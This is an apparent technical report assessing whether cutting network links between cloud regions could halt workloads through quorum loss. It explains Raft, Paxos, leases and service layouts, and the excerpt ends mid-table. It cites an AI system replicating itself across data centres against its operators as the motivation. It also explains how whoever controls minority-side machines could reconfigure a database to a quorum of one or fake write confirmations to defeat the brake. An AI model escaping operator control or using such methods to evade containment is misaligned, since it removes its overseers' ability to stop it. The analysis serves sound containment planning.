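# Quorum loss as a brake: what stops when cloud regions are cut off from one another

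## Regions, replicas and the idea of stopping services by cutting links

Cloud providers rent out computers in groups of data centres called regions. Services there usually keep several copies of their data on different machines, and many accept a change only when more than half of the copies agree to it. If a network failure cuts some copies off from the rest, the smaller group stops accepting changes until the connection returns. Engineers designed this stop to protect data, because two groups with no contact might otherwise record contradictory changes. In principle it could also serve as a brake, because someone who deliberately cut the links between regions might freeze the services that depend on agreement across them.

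### Regions and availability zones

A region is a provider's group of data centres in one geographic area, and the provider runs it largely independently of its other regions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, isolates its regions from one another by design, and according to AWS's *Regions and Zones* it does not automatically copy a customer's resources between them. If a customer starts a virtual machine in Ireland, it exists only in Ireland.

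A cloud provider divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and networking, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others working. The zones of an AWS region are up to about 100 km apart, which AWS's *Availability Zones* presents as a compromise. A flood should not reach two of them, yet a message crosses between them in a few milliseconds, so a database can wait for another zone to store each write before confirming it to the customer. Between continents this wait is far longer, and many services avoid it by sending the distant copy afterwards. Google Cloud aims for at least three zones per region, but its *Geography and regions* lists four regions (Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal) whose three zones still share one or two physical data centres.

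While designing its second region, in Ireland, AWS considered building one seamless global network. Its storage service, S3, would have been "one big S3" whose data customers could read and change from either region. AWS decided against this because errors might then spread between regions and cause very large outages, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

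That decision makes it harder to stop services by cutting regions apart. AWS's *Regional services* lists the message queue SQS and the database DynamoDB as examples of services that AWS builds across several zones of a region. When all the copies of a customer's data sit in one region, they can still reach one another after that region is cut off. Users elsewhere lose access, but the service keeps working for anything inside the region, including whatever the cut was meant to stop.

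Other services span regions. Google offers multiregional versions of several databases and storage services, including Spanner, Firestore and Cloud Storage, and keeps global settings such as access policies and firewall rules in replicated databases. Cutting the links between regions can disrupt services like these, but Google designed the multiregional ones to survive the loss of any single region.

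### How copies come to disagree

Services copy their data because machines fail. *Managing Critical State*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its systems running, notes that hard drives break, processes crash, and a natural disaster can take out several data centres in a region at once. Each copy is kept on its own machine and is called a replica. Replicas create a new problem because they can come to hold different data.

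Suppose a bank keeps the balance of a joint account, 100, on two replicas, one in Ireland and one in Virginia, and the link between them fails. One account holder withdraws 80 through the Irish replica, and a few seconds later the other withdraws 80 through the Virginian one. Each replica finds 100 in its own record, approves the withdrawal and records a new balance of 20. The bank has now paid out 160 from an account that held 100.

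When the link comes back, both replicas show 20, so a program that compares only the balances detects no problem. Some databases settle conflicts by keeping the write with the latest timestamp. Here that rule also yields 20, and one of the two withdrawals is missing from the records. If each replica kept a list of withdrawals, the bank could merge the lists and get the correct balance, minus 60. But the bank never meant to allow that balance, and merging the records can't recover the cash.

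Split-brain is the condition in which two sides of a broken network both accept writes to the same data. A partition is a network fault or a deliberate cut that stops some machines from reaching others while all of them keep running. The AWS document *Partitions* instead uses the word to mean a group of regions with its own system of identities and permissions, such as the regions in China.

Accidental partitions are common enough that engineers have to plan for them. In the early 2010s aphyr and Bailis, two specialists in distributed systems, gathered published accounts of network failures. One account covered Chubby, the service that tracks which of Google's programs holds a lock. Over 700 days Google counted nine Chubby outages longer than 30 seconds. Four came from network maintenance and two from suspected connectivity problems.

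During a partition the bank can keep paying out at both replicas and risk overpaying, or turn customers away at one of them. The CAP theorem (for consistency, availability and partition tolerance) generalises this dilemma to all distributed systems, none of which can keep every copy consistent, serve requests at every copy and tolerate partitions all at once. Because cables will break, designers in practice choose between the first two. The trade-off is older than cloud computing. Davidson, Garcia-Molina and Skeen (1984) surveyed strategies for handling it in *Consistency in a Partitioned Network* and compared them by how well they kept data correct and how much service they preserved.

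A service can respond to a cut differently for different operations. A bank could accept deposits on both sides, because their order doesn't affect the total, but allow withdrawals on only one side. Some stores accept every write everywhere and resolve conflicts later, an approach known as eventual consistency. Such a store keeps running when the links between its replicas are cut, but it has more conflicts to resolve afterward.

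### Majorities, quorums and quorum loss

With two replicas, one cannot safely take over whenever the other goes silent, because a dead machine and a cut cable produce the same silence. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had this problem in December 2012, in an incident that aphyr and Bailis describe. Its file servers worked in pairs, and each server was set to shut down a partner that stopped responding and take over its files. A fault in the network equipment blocked traffic for 90 seconds. The servers sent each other shutdown commands, but the blocked network delayed them, and in some pairs both machines became active. When traffic flowed again, the delayed commands arrived and both machines shut down. Recovery took five hours.

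The usual solution is to add replicas and count votes. A voter is a replica whose agreement counts towards accepting a write, and a consensus group is the set of voters that jointly decide the order of writes to one piece of data. The quorum is the number of voters that must agree. In most systems it is the smallest whole number above half the group, so three voters need two and five need three. The two sides of a cut cannot both contain more than half of the voters, so they can never both have such a quorum.

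If the bank has a third replica, in Oregon, and the same accident happens again, the cut isolates Ireland. Virginia and Oregon can still reach each other, so they have two of the three votes, approve one withdrawal of 80 and record a balance of 20. The Irish replica still shows 100, but it refuses the other withdrawal because it cannot collect a second vote. When the link returns, it copies the new balance. The bank has paid out 80 in total.

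Quorum loss means that the voters that can still reach one another are too few to form a quorum, as happens to the Irish replica during the cut. Machines on a side without a quorum are said to be on the minority side, though that side can hold half the voters. A group of four needs three for a quorum, so a cut down the middle leaves both halves without one. *Recovery from Quorum Loss*, a guide from Gardener, a project that manages computing clusters, defines quorum loss as a majority of a group's members being down. That definition works for odd-sized groups, but a group of four loses its quorum when only two members are missing.

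The documentation of etcd, a small database in which many clusters keep their settings, recommends an odd number of voters and says that a partition will then always leave a majority side that can carry on. That is true if the partition cuts the group in two. A cut into three can split five voters into groups of two, two and one, none of which has the three votes needed for a write. Such a cut is rare in normal operation, but a planner who wants to freeze the service may try to cause one.

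Several widely used systems follow the majority rule. *Failure modes*, a page for an older version of the etcd database, states that the majority side remains available, the minority side does not, and split-brain cannot occur. RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, also resumes work on the majority side for its majority-based queues, according to its *Clustering and Network Partitions* page.

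The rule protects only customers who turn it on. aphyr and Bailis quote a user of the database MongoDB whose primary, the replica that takes the writes, lost contact with its two partners during a network fault at Amazon. A new primary took over. Two hours later the old primary rejoined and, by the user's account, rolled back everything on the new one, so the team lost two hours of writes. The user blamed the team's own settings, which had not required a majority to confirm each write. To tell whether a cut will stop a database, a planner has to know how each customer configured it as well as which database it is.

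A freeze of this sort is also temporary. Gardener distinguishes permanent quorum loss, in which disks or machines are gone and an operator must rebuild the group by hand, from transient quorum loss, in which voters only lose contact with one another. After a transient loss, etcd resumes on its own once the network recovers. A deliberate cut that leaves the machines intact causes a transient loss, which is a large part of its appeal as an emergency measure.

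### Stateful services, stateless services and running programs

A stateful service keeps a record that must outlast any single request, such as account balances or a list of users. A stateless service keeps no such record. For example, a program that turns account data into web pages can run as twenty identical copies, and an operator can replace any of them without losing data. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, calls an application running on it a workload. Its *Workloads* documentation describes one tool for running interchangeable copies and another for copies that track state.

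Quorum loss directly affects only stateful services. The program that draws the bank's web pages doesn't vote, so it will keep running during a partition. It may show an old balance or an error instead of the balance, and its payment button will fail because the database can't accept writes without a quorum.

A program already in a machine's memory, such as a simulation halfway through a calculation or an AI model answering requests, may run for a while without the database. It stops only when it reaches a step that cannot proceed without a write. It also doesn't need the control plane, the provider's software for starting, stopping and changing machines. Capital One, a bank and large AWS customer, points out in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* that the control plane for Amazon's virtual machines can fail or be switched off without affecting any machine that is already running.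 Amazon has good reasons to want this. A cut that freezes every database may therefore leave a great deal of computing untouched.

### The proposal

This report assesses the proposal that an operator or a government could deliberately cut the network links between cloud regions, while leaving the machines running, to halt the workloads whose databases lose their quorum.

An operator normally stops a program by sending it a command or shutting down its machine, which requires working access to that machine. Cutting the links between regions is appealing because a majority-based database refuses writes when it can't reach a majority of its replicas, whatever the program does next. This works even if the program doesn't respond to commands and nobody knows which machines it runs on.

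However, cutting links stops writes on the minority side only if the database there follows the quorum rules. Google distinguishes failures in which a machine crashes or falls silent from Byzantine failures, in which a bug or an attacker makes it send false messages, and notes that handling Byzantine failures adds a lot of overhead. Most commonly used majority-based systems guard only against crashes and silence. Someone who controls the machines on the minority side could reconfigure the database there as a group of one, with a quorum of one, and it would start accepting writes again.

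People are interested in such a brake because an AI system might copy itself, or act, across many data centres against its operators' wishes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, report that researchers have already seen warning signs of autonomous replication in advanced models, and caution that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a system that has escaped human control. Cutting the links between regions would act on the infrastructure such a system runs on, but it would also disrupt every hospital and payment processor whose voting replicas are on both sides of those links.

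A planner therefore has to find out how the smaller side of a cut stops writing and how quickly, where each service's voters are, and which cuts would leave which services without a quorum. The planner also has to know which programs keep running anyway and whether real software stops as its designers intended. If it does, somebody must keep the isolated side from starting to write again, and later reconnect the regions without losing or duplicating data. The planner needs these answers to decide whether the benefits of a cut outweigh the harm.

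## How the smaller side of a cut stops writing

The smaller side of a cut stops confirming writes immediately, even before anyone detects the cut, because the votes it needs can no longer reach it. The old leader (the voter that receives writes and passes them to the others) may keep answering reads for several seconds, and the larger side has to choose a new leader before it can take writes again.

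Most majority-based databases use the Paxos or Raft protocol, or a close relative. In both, each voter keeps a log, which is a numbered list of commands, and carries out the commands in order. Voters that start with the same data and carry out the same log end up with the same data, so they only have to agree on which command belongs at each position. At the bank with the joint account, position 41 might hold "withdraw 80", and every voter that reaches it with a balance of 100 then records 20.

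### Why both sides cannot have a majority

Suppose a group has n voters and a quorum is any q of them, where q is more than n/2. Any two quorums share at least one voter, because 2q is more than n. With five voters, for example, two quorums of three that didn't overlap would need six voters. A clean cut puts each voter on only one side, so at most one side can contain a quorum.

The same counting applies to quorums that form at different times. If three of five voters store a write before the cut, and three of five choose a new leader after it, at least one voter took part in both. The write survives the change of leader because that voter has stored it. Some systems use quorums that are not majorities, which is safe as long as the quorums that must overlap still do.

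### Paxos

Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, starts with the problem of choosing a single value, such as the command for position 41. If each voter accepted only the first value it received, three proposals arriving at about the same time might split five voters two, two and one, and no value would have a majority. Voters must therefore be able to accept more than one proposal, but a later proposal must not overturn a value that a majority has already accepted. To prevent this, Lamport gives every proposal a unique number and puts it through two phases.

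1. The proposer picks a number and asks the voters to promise that they will accept no proposal with a lower one. Each voter that promises also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if there is one.
2. Once a majority has promised, the proposer sends out its proposal. If any reply reported an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered of these in place of its own. A voter accepts unless it has since promised to respect a higher number.

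Suppose there are five voters, A to E, and A, B and C have accepted a withdrawal x as proposal 1. They are a majority, so the group has chosen x. D has received none of these messages and tries to propose a different withdrawal, y, as proposal 2. D needs promises from three voters. Any three include at least one of A, B and C, which reports x in its reply, so D has to propose x instead. If a cut leaves D in contact with only E, D collects two promises, its own and E's, so it never reaches the second phase and can't propose anything.

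Each voter writes its reply to disk before sending it, so a restart does not erase a promise. The group normally picks one leader to avoid two rounds of messages for every write. The leader completes the first phase once for all future positions in the log, so each write then needs only the second phase. A leader isolated by a cut has already completed the first phase, but it still needs a majority to accept each new write.

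### Raft

Raft reaches the same result with rules that are easier to follow. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed it to be easy to understand, and when they taught both protocols to 43 students, 33 did better on the Raft questions. Raft is now widely used, and *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) lists the databases MongoDB, CockroachDB, TiDB and YugabyteDB among its users.

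Raft divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader. The leader sends regular heartbeat messages to the other voters, called followers. A follower that receives no heartbeat for a set period, the election timeout, starts an election by raising its term number by one, voting for itself and asking the others for their votes. Each voter has one vote per term and refuses any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. The more up-to-date log is the one whose last entry has the higher term or, if those terms are equal, the longer log.

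To win an election, a candidate needs votes from a majority of the whole group, including voters that do not answer in the group's size. If the majority were taken only from reachable voters, two isolated machines could elect a leader. Two such machines cannot vote to shrink the group either. In the procedure that Ongaro and Ousterhout describe, a change of membership is an entry in the log, and while it is under way every decision needs majorities of both the old group and the new one. A minority can get around this rule only if someone overrides the protocol.

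When a client sends a write, the leader adds it to its log with the current term number and sends the entry to the followers. Once a majority, including the leader, has stored the entry, the leader commits it, carries out the command and reports success to the client. The followers learn from later messages how far through the log they may carry out commands.

The voting rule protects committed entries. A majority has stored each one, and any new leader needs votes from a majority, so at least one voter has stored the entry. That voter refuses a candidate whose log is behind its own. Ongaro and Ousterhout prove from this that every later leader holds every committed entry.

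### A cut through five voters

Suppose A leads in term 1 and all five voters hold the same five committed entries. A cut then leaves A and B on one side and C, D and E on the other.

A client on the smaller side sends A a write, x. A puts x at position 6 and B stores it too, making two of the three copies A needs. A keeps resending x to C, D and E, but nothing arrives. A cannot commit x, so it never confirms the write, and the client eventually stops waiting.

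On the larger side, the heartbeats have stopped, and C's timeout happens to run out first. C starts term 2, votes for itself, receives votes from D and E, and becomes leader. It puts a blank entry at position 6, as every new Raft leader does at the start of its term, and then a client's write, y, at position 7. D and E store both entries, and C commits them. The group now has two leaders, A in term 1 and C in term 2. Raft allows this because only the leader with the higher term can commit anything.

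When the links return, C sends A its entries from position 6 onward. The message also identifies the entry at position 5, so A can check that the two logs match up to there. They match, but A finds a conflict at position 6, so it deletes x and stores C's entries instead. A has also received a term number higher than its own, so it becomes a follower.

| | Log on A and B | Log on C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
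| Before the cut | positions 1–5 | positions 1–5 |
| During the cut | positions 1–5, then x (term 1) | positions 1–5, then a blank entry and y (term 2) |
| After reconnection | positions 1–5, blank entry, y | positions 1–5, blank entry, y |

If A stepped down during the cut, the smaller side may have held one failed election after another and raised its term number to, say, 9. When A and B reconnect, C receives the higher number and steps down too, and the group has to elect a leader again. Neither A nor B can win, because their last entry dates from term 1. The last entry on C, D and E dates from term 2, so those three refuse to vote for them.

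### When the write survives the cut

The outcome changes if x reached C just before the links went down. Three of the five voters, A, B and C, then hold x, but neither side can determine this. C's confirmation never reaches A, so A has confirmations only from itself and B, and the client sees the same timeout as before.

On the larger side, D's timer might run out first. D asks C for its vote, and C refuses because C's log is one entry longer. D and E have only two votes between them, so only C can win there.

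Even then, C cannot commit x just because a majority of voters hold a copy. Ongaro and Ousterhout describe a sequence of crashes in which three of five voters hold an entry from an earlier term, yet a later leader overwrites it. That leader could win the election because the last entry in its log came from a newer term. A Raft leader therefore counts copies only of entries from its own term when deciding what to commit. C adds its blank entry at position 7 and sends D and E everything through position 7. Once they have stored it, C commits position 7 and everything before it, including x.

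So the bank has carried out a withdrawal that appeared to the client to have failed. A timeout means only that the client does not know the result. If the client tries again, the account may lose 80 twice. Ongaro and Ousterhout address this by having each client number its commands, so that the database can recognise a repeat and return the earlier result without acting again.

Cutting links on purpose leaves a small gap, because the cut doesn't cancel requests already on their way. An order to start a hundred machines, sent a moment before the links go down, may take effect on the larger side a few seconds later.

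### Why better engineering cannot remove the freeze

Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved the CAP theorem, which the introduction stated roughly. In their proof, consistency means that the service behaves as if a single machine handled requests one at a time, so a read that begins after a write has finished must return the value from that write or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine gets a valid response, however long it takes.

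Suppose a service stays both consistent and available during a partition. A client writes a new value on one side, and because the service is available, that side has to confirm the write. Another client then reads on the other side, which also has to answer. No message about the write has reached that side, so its state is the same as if nobody had written anything, and it returns the old value. This violates consistency, which contradicts the assumption.

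Gilbert and Lynch then gave every machine a clock that runs at the same rate as the others, so that a machine can detect when a reply is overdue. The result still holds, because a machine that detects the partition cannot determine what happened on the other side.

A strictly consistent database therefore can't avoid the freeze through cleverer design, which is the best theoretical support for using a cut as a brake. But the theorem only establishes that some requests must fail, not which ones. In a majority protocol, that depends on which side has most of the voters. If the system the operator wants to stop is on the side with three of the five voters, it can keep writing while the other side freezes.

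The larger side is not guaranteed to carry on either. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no protocol can be certain of reaching a decision if even one machine may stop without warning. They assumed that every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long, and that machines have no synchronised clocks, so no machine can tell a dead partner from a slow one. Their proof starts from a state in which either outcome is possible and shows that some order of message deliveries always keeps both possible, so the group may never decide.

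Paxos can get stuck in such a loop. One proposer collects promises for proposal 1, but before the first can finish, a second proposer collects promises for proposal 2. The voters now ignore proposal 1, so the first proposer tries again with proposal 3, which blocks proposal 2, and so on. While this continues, the voters choose no value, so they never disagree about the result.

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their impossibility result does not rule out practical solutions, and designers get around it with timers and randomness. Raft picks each election timeout at random from a range, so one candidate usually starts well before the others. This works if exchanging messages takes much less time than the timeout, and the timeout is much shorter than the average time between failures of a single machine.

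But the timers can fail to produce a stable leader when the network only partly works. A post on dotat.at discusses a six-hour outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in which a switch partly failed and etcd, the settings database, could not keep a stable leader. This can happen under Raft's basic rules with just three voters. If the leader and one follower lose contact with each other but both can still reach the third voter, the follower keeps timing out and starting elections, and its higher term number keeps forcing the leader to step down. A partial cut might therefore stop a group that would have kept running after a complete one. An attacker can also slow these protocols by targeting whichever machine is leader. In tests by Tennage, an alternative named Baxos handled up to 128% more requests than Multi-Paxos and Raft under such attacks.

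### Heartbeats, timeouts and the old leader

After a clean cut, the timers determine how soon the larger side recovers. Ongaro and Ousterhout suggested election timeouts of 150 to 300 milliseconds. Production systems wait longer, typically 1 to 10 seconds according to Davis and colleagues, so that a brief delay doesn't set off an election. By default, etcd sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and has an election timeout of one second.

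Those defaults suit machines close together. etcd's *Tuning* warns that they may need changing for a group that spans several data centres. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend an election timeout about ten times as long as a message exchange between voters. If an exchange between continents takes 150 milliseconds, the timeout would be about 1.5 seconds. Groups that span distant regions, the ones a regional cut can affect, therefore tend to elect a new leader more slowly than groups within one region.

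The isolated leader needs a timer too. Under Raft's basic rules, it remains leader until it receives a higher term number, which can't happen while the cut lasts. It commits nothing but keeps taking requests. A bug report for Apache Kudu, a storage system for data analysis, describes a leader that lost its majority but kept queuing writes and never timed them out. Eventually the queue filled up and new callers received errors, while earlier callers got no reply. The report concludes that a leader must step down by itself when it has had no successful heartbeat for longer than the election timeout.

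According to MongoDB's *Replica Set Elections*, a primary that can see only a minority of the voting machines steps down and becomes a secondary. In etcd, the leader on the minority side also steps down. In ZooKeeper, a coordination service that many older systems rely on, servers on a side with no leader return errors to both reads and writes, according to Apache ZooKeeper's *How ZooKeeper Handles Failure Scenarios*.

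When a leader on the smaller side steps down, users there see an error instead of a long wait. Their writes had already lost their majority when the links went down, so the election timeout does not affect when the smaller side stops writing.

### Reads last longer than writes

A read is harder to stop because a leader can answer it from its own copy. In the five-voter example, A could keep reporting a balance of 100 after C had committed a withdrawal of 80. To prevent this, before a leader answers, it has to make sure that no newer leader has replaced it.

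Raft's original method for reads is a quorum check, in which the leader exchanges messages with a majority before it answers each read. According to *CD-Raft* (2026), the leader also notes how far the log was committed when the read arrived, and carries out any remaining commands up to that point before it replies. When a user requests a consistent read, MongoDB writes an empty entry to the log and waits for a majority to store it. Under either method, a leader cut off from the majority can no longer serve up-to-date reads or commit writes.

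Quorum checks slow a system down. When Davis and colleagues replaced them with leases in LogCabin, the reference version of Raft, the number of writes it could handle rose from about 1,000 to about 10,000 a second, because reads and writes no longer competed for the same resources. A lease gives a server the right to act as leader for a limited time, during which it may answer reads without contacting the other servers.

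Many databases also offer stale reads, which any single running replica can serve but which may return old data. Gilbert and Lynch describe a service that asks a central machine for the current value and returns its own latest copy only if no reply comes in time.

| Request on the smaller side | What it requires | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A majority must store it | No confirmation while the cut lasts |
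| Up-to-date read with a quorum check | A majority must reply | Stops at once |
| Up-to-date read with a lease | The lease must still be valid | Continues until the lease ends |
| Stale read | One working replica | Continues for as long as the replica runs |

A program that only reads its settings or old records may keep working normally during the cut if it uses stale reads.

### Leases and clocks

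The leader obtains a lease by messaging the other voters, and each one that replies agrees not to help elect another leader for a fixed period. As *Bodega* (2025) explains, a leader that holds such agreements from a majority can safely conclude that no other leader does. It renews the lease with later messages, but each renewal also needs a majority, so an isolated leader can't extend its lease.

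The leader counts its lease from when it sent the message, and the other nodes count from when they received it. If all the clocks run at the same speed, the leader's lease therefore ends slightly before another node can take over.

The length of the lease is a compromise, because a short lease needs frequent renewal and a long one delays recovery when the leader fails. Chubby, Google's lock service, gives its leader a lease of a few seconds, and Google's database Spanner uses 10 seconds by default. TiDB's placement service, which directs its storage machines, also uses 10 seconds, and Davis and colleagues report that the system is unavailable for that long whenever the leader fails.

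In this example, A leads the same five voters and holds a 10-second lease. A sent its last successful renewal 2 seconds before the cut, and each message took 0.05 seconds to arrive. The voters may not elect another leader until the lease expires, and an election then takes 0.3 seconds.

| Seconds after the cut | What happens |
|---|---|
| −2 | A sends the last successful renewal |
| 0 | The links go down, and A can no longer commit writes |
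| 0 to 8 | A still answers up-to-date reads, and they are correct because nobody can commit a newer write |
| 8 | A's lease ends, and it stops answering up-to-date reads |
| 8.05 | The lease ends on C, D and E, which may now hold an election |
| about 8.35 | C becomes leader, and the larger side can write again |

For about eight seconds neither side can commit a write, and after that only the smaller side is still unable to. The pause would have lasted about ten seconds if A had renewed its lease at the moment of the cut.

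Now suppose that A's clock loses one second in every ten. The clock takes about 11.1 real seconds to count 10, so A treats its lease as valid until 9.1 seconds after the cut. C became leader at 8.35 seconds, so for about three-quarters of a second A may report a balance of 100 although C has already committed a withdrawal. Real clocks are usually far more accurate. One that drifts by 100 parts per million is off by a thousandth of a second after ten seconds, and designers cover this error by shortening the leader's lease or lengthening the others' wait by a small margin.

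The error affects only reads, because A still needs three votes to commit a withdrawal and has two, however wrong its clock is. The risk is greater when a program outside the group, such as one that holds a lock from Chubby, relies on its lease to change something that no vote protects. Engineers handle that case with fencing, which blocks a displaced leader from changing shared data.

Spanner reduces the uncertainty with clocks that report their own margin of error. Google equips its data centres with GPS receivers and atomic clocks, and in 2012 the average error was 4 milliseconds. Amazon has offered customers similar clocks since 2023, and on the AWS machines that Davis and colleagues tested, the average error was below 50 microseconds.

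### Recent work on Raft leases

Ongaro and Ousterhout mentioned leases only briefly, and programmers have made mistakes in filling in the details. Davis and colleagues list faults in two widely used versions of Raft. The version by the software company HashiCorp can return old data when messages arrive late or when a new leader has no record of the previous leader's lease. Users reported this in 2016. The etcd version miscalculates the time at which a lease runs out, which a user reported in 2024. Both faults were still open when the LeaseGuard paper went to press. Leases have been rare in Raft systems, so most of these systems either accept the overhead of quorum checks or do not guarantee up-to-date reads.

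MongoDB's cloud service runs about 200,000 groups, and half of them hold an election in any given week, so a fault that appears only during elections will appear often in practice.

In LeaseGuard, the log serves as the lease. A leader may answer reads as long as its newest committed entry is younger than a fixed age. Every Raft leader holds all committed entries, so any later leader has that entry and must wait until the entry has passed that age before committing anything new. Since only commits renew the lease, a leader that sends heartbeats but cannot write, for instance because its disk has failed, loses its position. Under older designs, it could remain leader indefinitely.

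The new leader can store writes while it waits. In the worked example, if A's newest committed entry was 2 seconds old at the cut, C could win an election within a second or so, start storing writes on D and E, and confirm them all together about 8 seconds after the cut. Until then, A and C could both answer reads correctly, since neither could commit anything new.

C may hold entries from A's term with no record of whether A committed them, and it must reject reads that depend on those entries. In a test with a half-second wait, clients sent 10,000 reads to the new leader and 9,930 succeeded. This scheme needs clocks with a known margin of error, because without them two successive leaders may place the end of the old lease at different times.

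*Bodega* aims to let replicas other than the leader serve up-to-date reads from their own copies, also under leases. During a regional cut, these designs mainly shorten the interruption on the larger side. The smaller side still can't commit writes, but isolated machines may more often keep answering reads correctly for some seconds.

### Voters that lie

Everything so far assumes that voters fail only by stopping. Lamport assumed that machines could crash and restart, and that messages could arrive late, twice or never, but not corrupted. Raft makes the same assumptions, which cover power cuts and broken cables but not a machine under an intruder's control.

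A machine that votes twice in the same term can break the protocol. Suppose a fault cuts A and B off from D and E but leaves C able to reach both sides, and C votes for both A and D in the same term. A then has the votes of A, B and C, and D has those of C, D and E, so each has a majority and both can commit. Any two majorities still share a voter, but this prevents two leaders only if the shared voter votes once per term.

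An intruder who controls A can also get around the quorum requirement without any votes. A Raft client receives the result of its write from the leader alone, so the intruder can have A report that x succeeded, and the client has no evidence to the contrary. The true log on C, D and E stays correct, but programs on the smaller side would go on working from A's false confirmations. If a system has taken over the database machines in its own region, the votes therefore protect the data elsewhere but do little to stop activity inside that region.

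Byzantine protocols need at least four voters to tolerate one lying voter, according to Compute Reference's *Consensus Protocols*. With a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two voters, so at least one shared voter is honest. In general, tolerating f liars takes 3f + 1 voters and a quorum of 2f + 1. The client also waits for the same answer from f + 1 voters, so f liars cannot fake a confirmation.

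A group running a Byzantine protocol is easier to freeze because it needs a larger quorum. With seven voters, it needs five votes to commit, while Raft needs only four. If a cut splits the voters into four and three, a Raft group keeps running on the larger side, but a Byzantine group stops on both. Few common databases use Byzantine protocols, and the protection fails when too many voters send false messages. A group of seven can tolerate two such voters, so an intruder who controls a region with three could still get programs there to accept false confirmation that their writes had succeeded.

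## Finding where a service's voting replicas sit

A cut takes votes away from a service only if it separates that service's voters. Most cloud services keep all their voters in one region, so a cut between regions doesn't take away any of their votes.

To find the exceptions, a planner has to look up each service in its provider's documentation and then check how each customer has configured it. A product's name is a poor guide because many products come in several forms that respond to the same cut in opposite ways.

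### Four classes of service

Services fall into four classes, according to which regions have to take part before a write counts as accepted.

Single-region services keep each voting replica in a different zone of that region. Google's regional Spanner configuration has three voters in three zones. Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs on demand, commits its settings to a quorum within the region and never copies them to another.

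Speed is a large part of the reason. According to Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages*, waiting for a second region typically adds tens or hundreds of milliseconds to each write, and many Google products copy data between zones before confirming a write but only a few do so between regions. AWS (2024), in a paper on how it keeps failures from spreading, argues that most customers can be reliable enough within one region. This advice steers customers towards keeping everything in one region, though it is not data on where their databases actually sit.

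Services with cross-region voting can't confirm a write without a voter in another region. Spanner's multi-region form has two voters in each of two regions and a witness, a voter that breaks ties, in a third. Firestore, Google's document database, has the same layout in its multi-region form. CockroachDB, a database that customers can run on any cloud, can spread five voters over three regions in the same way, but only if the customer asks for it. Cockroach Labs, which makes it, says the default is meant to survive only the loss of a zone. According to an older version of its manual, all three default voters are in one home region, and each of the other regions has a non-voting copy.

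AWS began offering two databases of this kind in 2025. Aurora DSQL, a relational database, became generally available in May (AWS, *Amazon Aurora DSQL is now generally available*, 2025). In its multi-region form, two regions serve customers and a third, the witness, holds only a limited stretch of the log. In June, DynamoDB gained a strongly consistent mode for tables that span regions. This mode requires exactly three regions, one of which may be a witness, and DynamoDB confirms a write only after it reaches a second region.

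Single-writer services accept writes in one region and copy them to the others afterwards. Google's Cloud SQL and AlloyDB work this way when a customer adds replicas in other regions. If the writing region is cut off from the others, it carries on, and the replicas elsewhere can serve only stale reads. Programs near those replicas can't write, but quorum loss isn't the cause. An operator can restore writes there by promoting a replica. In Cloud SQL, Google leaves that decision to the customer because promotion can cause split-brain, where the old primary holds transactions that never reached the new one.

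In the last class, every region accepts writes on its own and the service merges conflicts later. DynamoDB global tables, which span regions, work this way by default. Each region normally copies its writes to the others within a second, according to AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work*. If two regions change the same item, DynamoDB keeps the change with the latest timestamp. Google's Bigtable, a database for very large datasets, also copies data between regions after accepting it.

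In October 2025, a DNS fault left programs unable to find DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's report on the outage, customers with global tables could still use their replicas in other regions, although copying to and from Virginia fell far behind. The outage is good evidence that the remaining regions keep working, but weaker evidence about how an isolated region behaves, because programs inside Virginia couldn't reach the database through its public address either.

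### Voters on the same continent

Even when voters sit in several regions, those regions are usually close together. According to Google Cloud's *Instance configurations*, Spanner's voting regions are generally less than a thousand miles apart, which keeps writes fast. DynamoDB's strongly consistent tables must stay within one of three sets of regions, in the United States, in Europe, or in Japan and South Korea, so no such table can have voters on both sides of the Atlantic.

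Google sells Spanner configurations that cover three continents. One of them, nam-eur-asia1, has five voting replicas in Iowa, Oklahoma and South Carolina, and read-only replicas in Belgium and Taiwan. If someone cut every cable between the United States and the rest of the world, programs in Belgium could read old data but not write, while programs in Iowa could still do both.

A planner who wants to remove votes therefore has to cut links within a continent, such as those between Ohio and Virginia. These links probably carry far more of an economy's ordinary traffic than links between continents, so cutting them would do more damage. A cut along a national border would split a few voting groups. One Spanner configuration has its voters in London, Belgium and the Netherlands, and another has them in Northern Virginia, South Carolina and Montréal. Such a cut would isolate London or Montréal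 with two of the five votes. CockroachDB's customers choose their own regions, so their voters may be farther apart, which would make writes slower.

### Looking up a service

Providers write about outages for customers who want to know what will still work, and this can mislead a planner. Google's guide describes a single-region storage bucket as offline until the failed region returns. That is correct if a flood has stopped the machines, but if the region has only been cut off from other regions, programs inside it can keep using the bucket.

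The table below marks a behaviour as inferred when it follows from where the voters sit and the provider documents only the loss of a whole region. Among the table's sources, AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Aurora DSQL* describes that database's layout, and *DSQL Vignette* (Brooker, 2024) describes how it behaves during a partition. Brooker is an AWS engineer and wrote his account about six months before the release.

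| Service and form | Class | When a cut isolates one region | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner, regional | One region | Inferred: writes continue inside | Google Cloud, undated |
| Aurora DSQL, single-region | One region | Inferred: writes continue inside | AWS, undated |
| CockroachDB, default | One region | Inferred: writes continue where the voters are | Cockroach Labs, version 26.3 |
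| BigQuery, "multi-region" | One region | Inferred: writes continue in the region that holds the data | Google Cloud, May 2024 |
| Spanner, multi-region | Cross-region voting | The other regions carry on. Inferred: the isolated one stops writing | Google Cloud, May 2024 |
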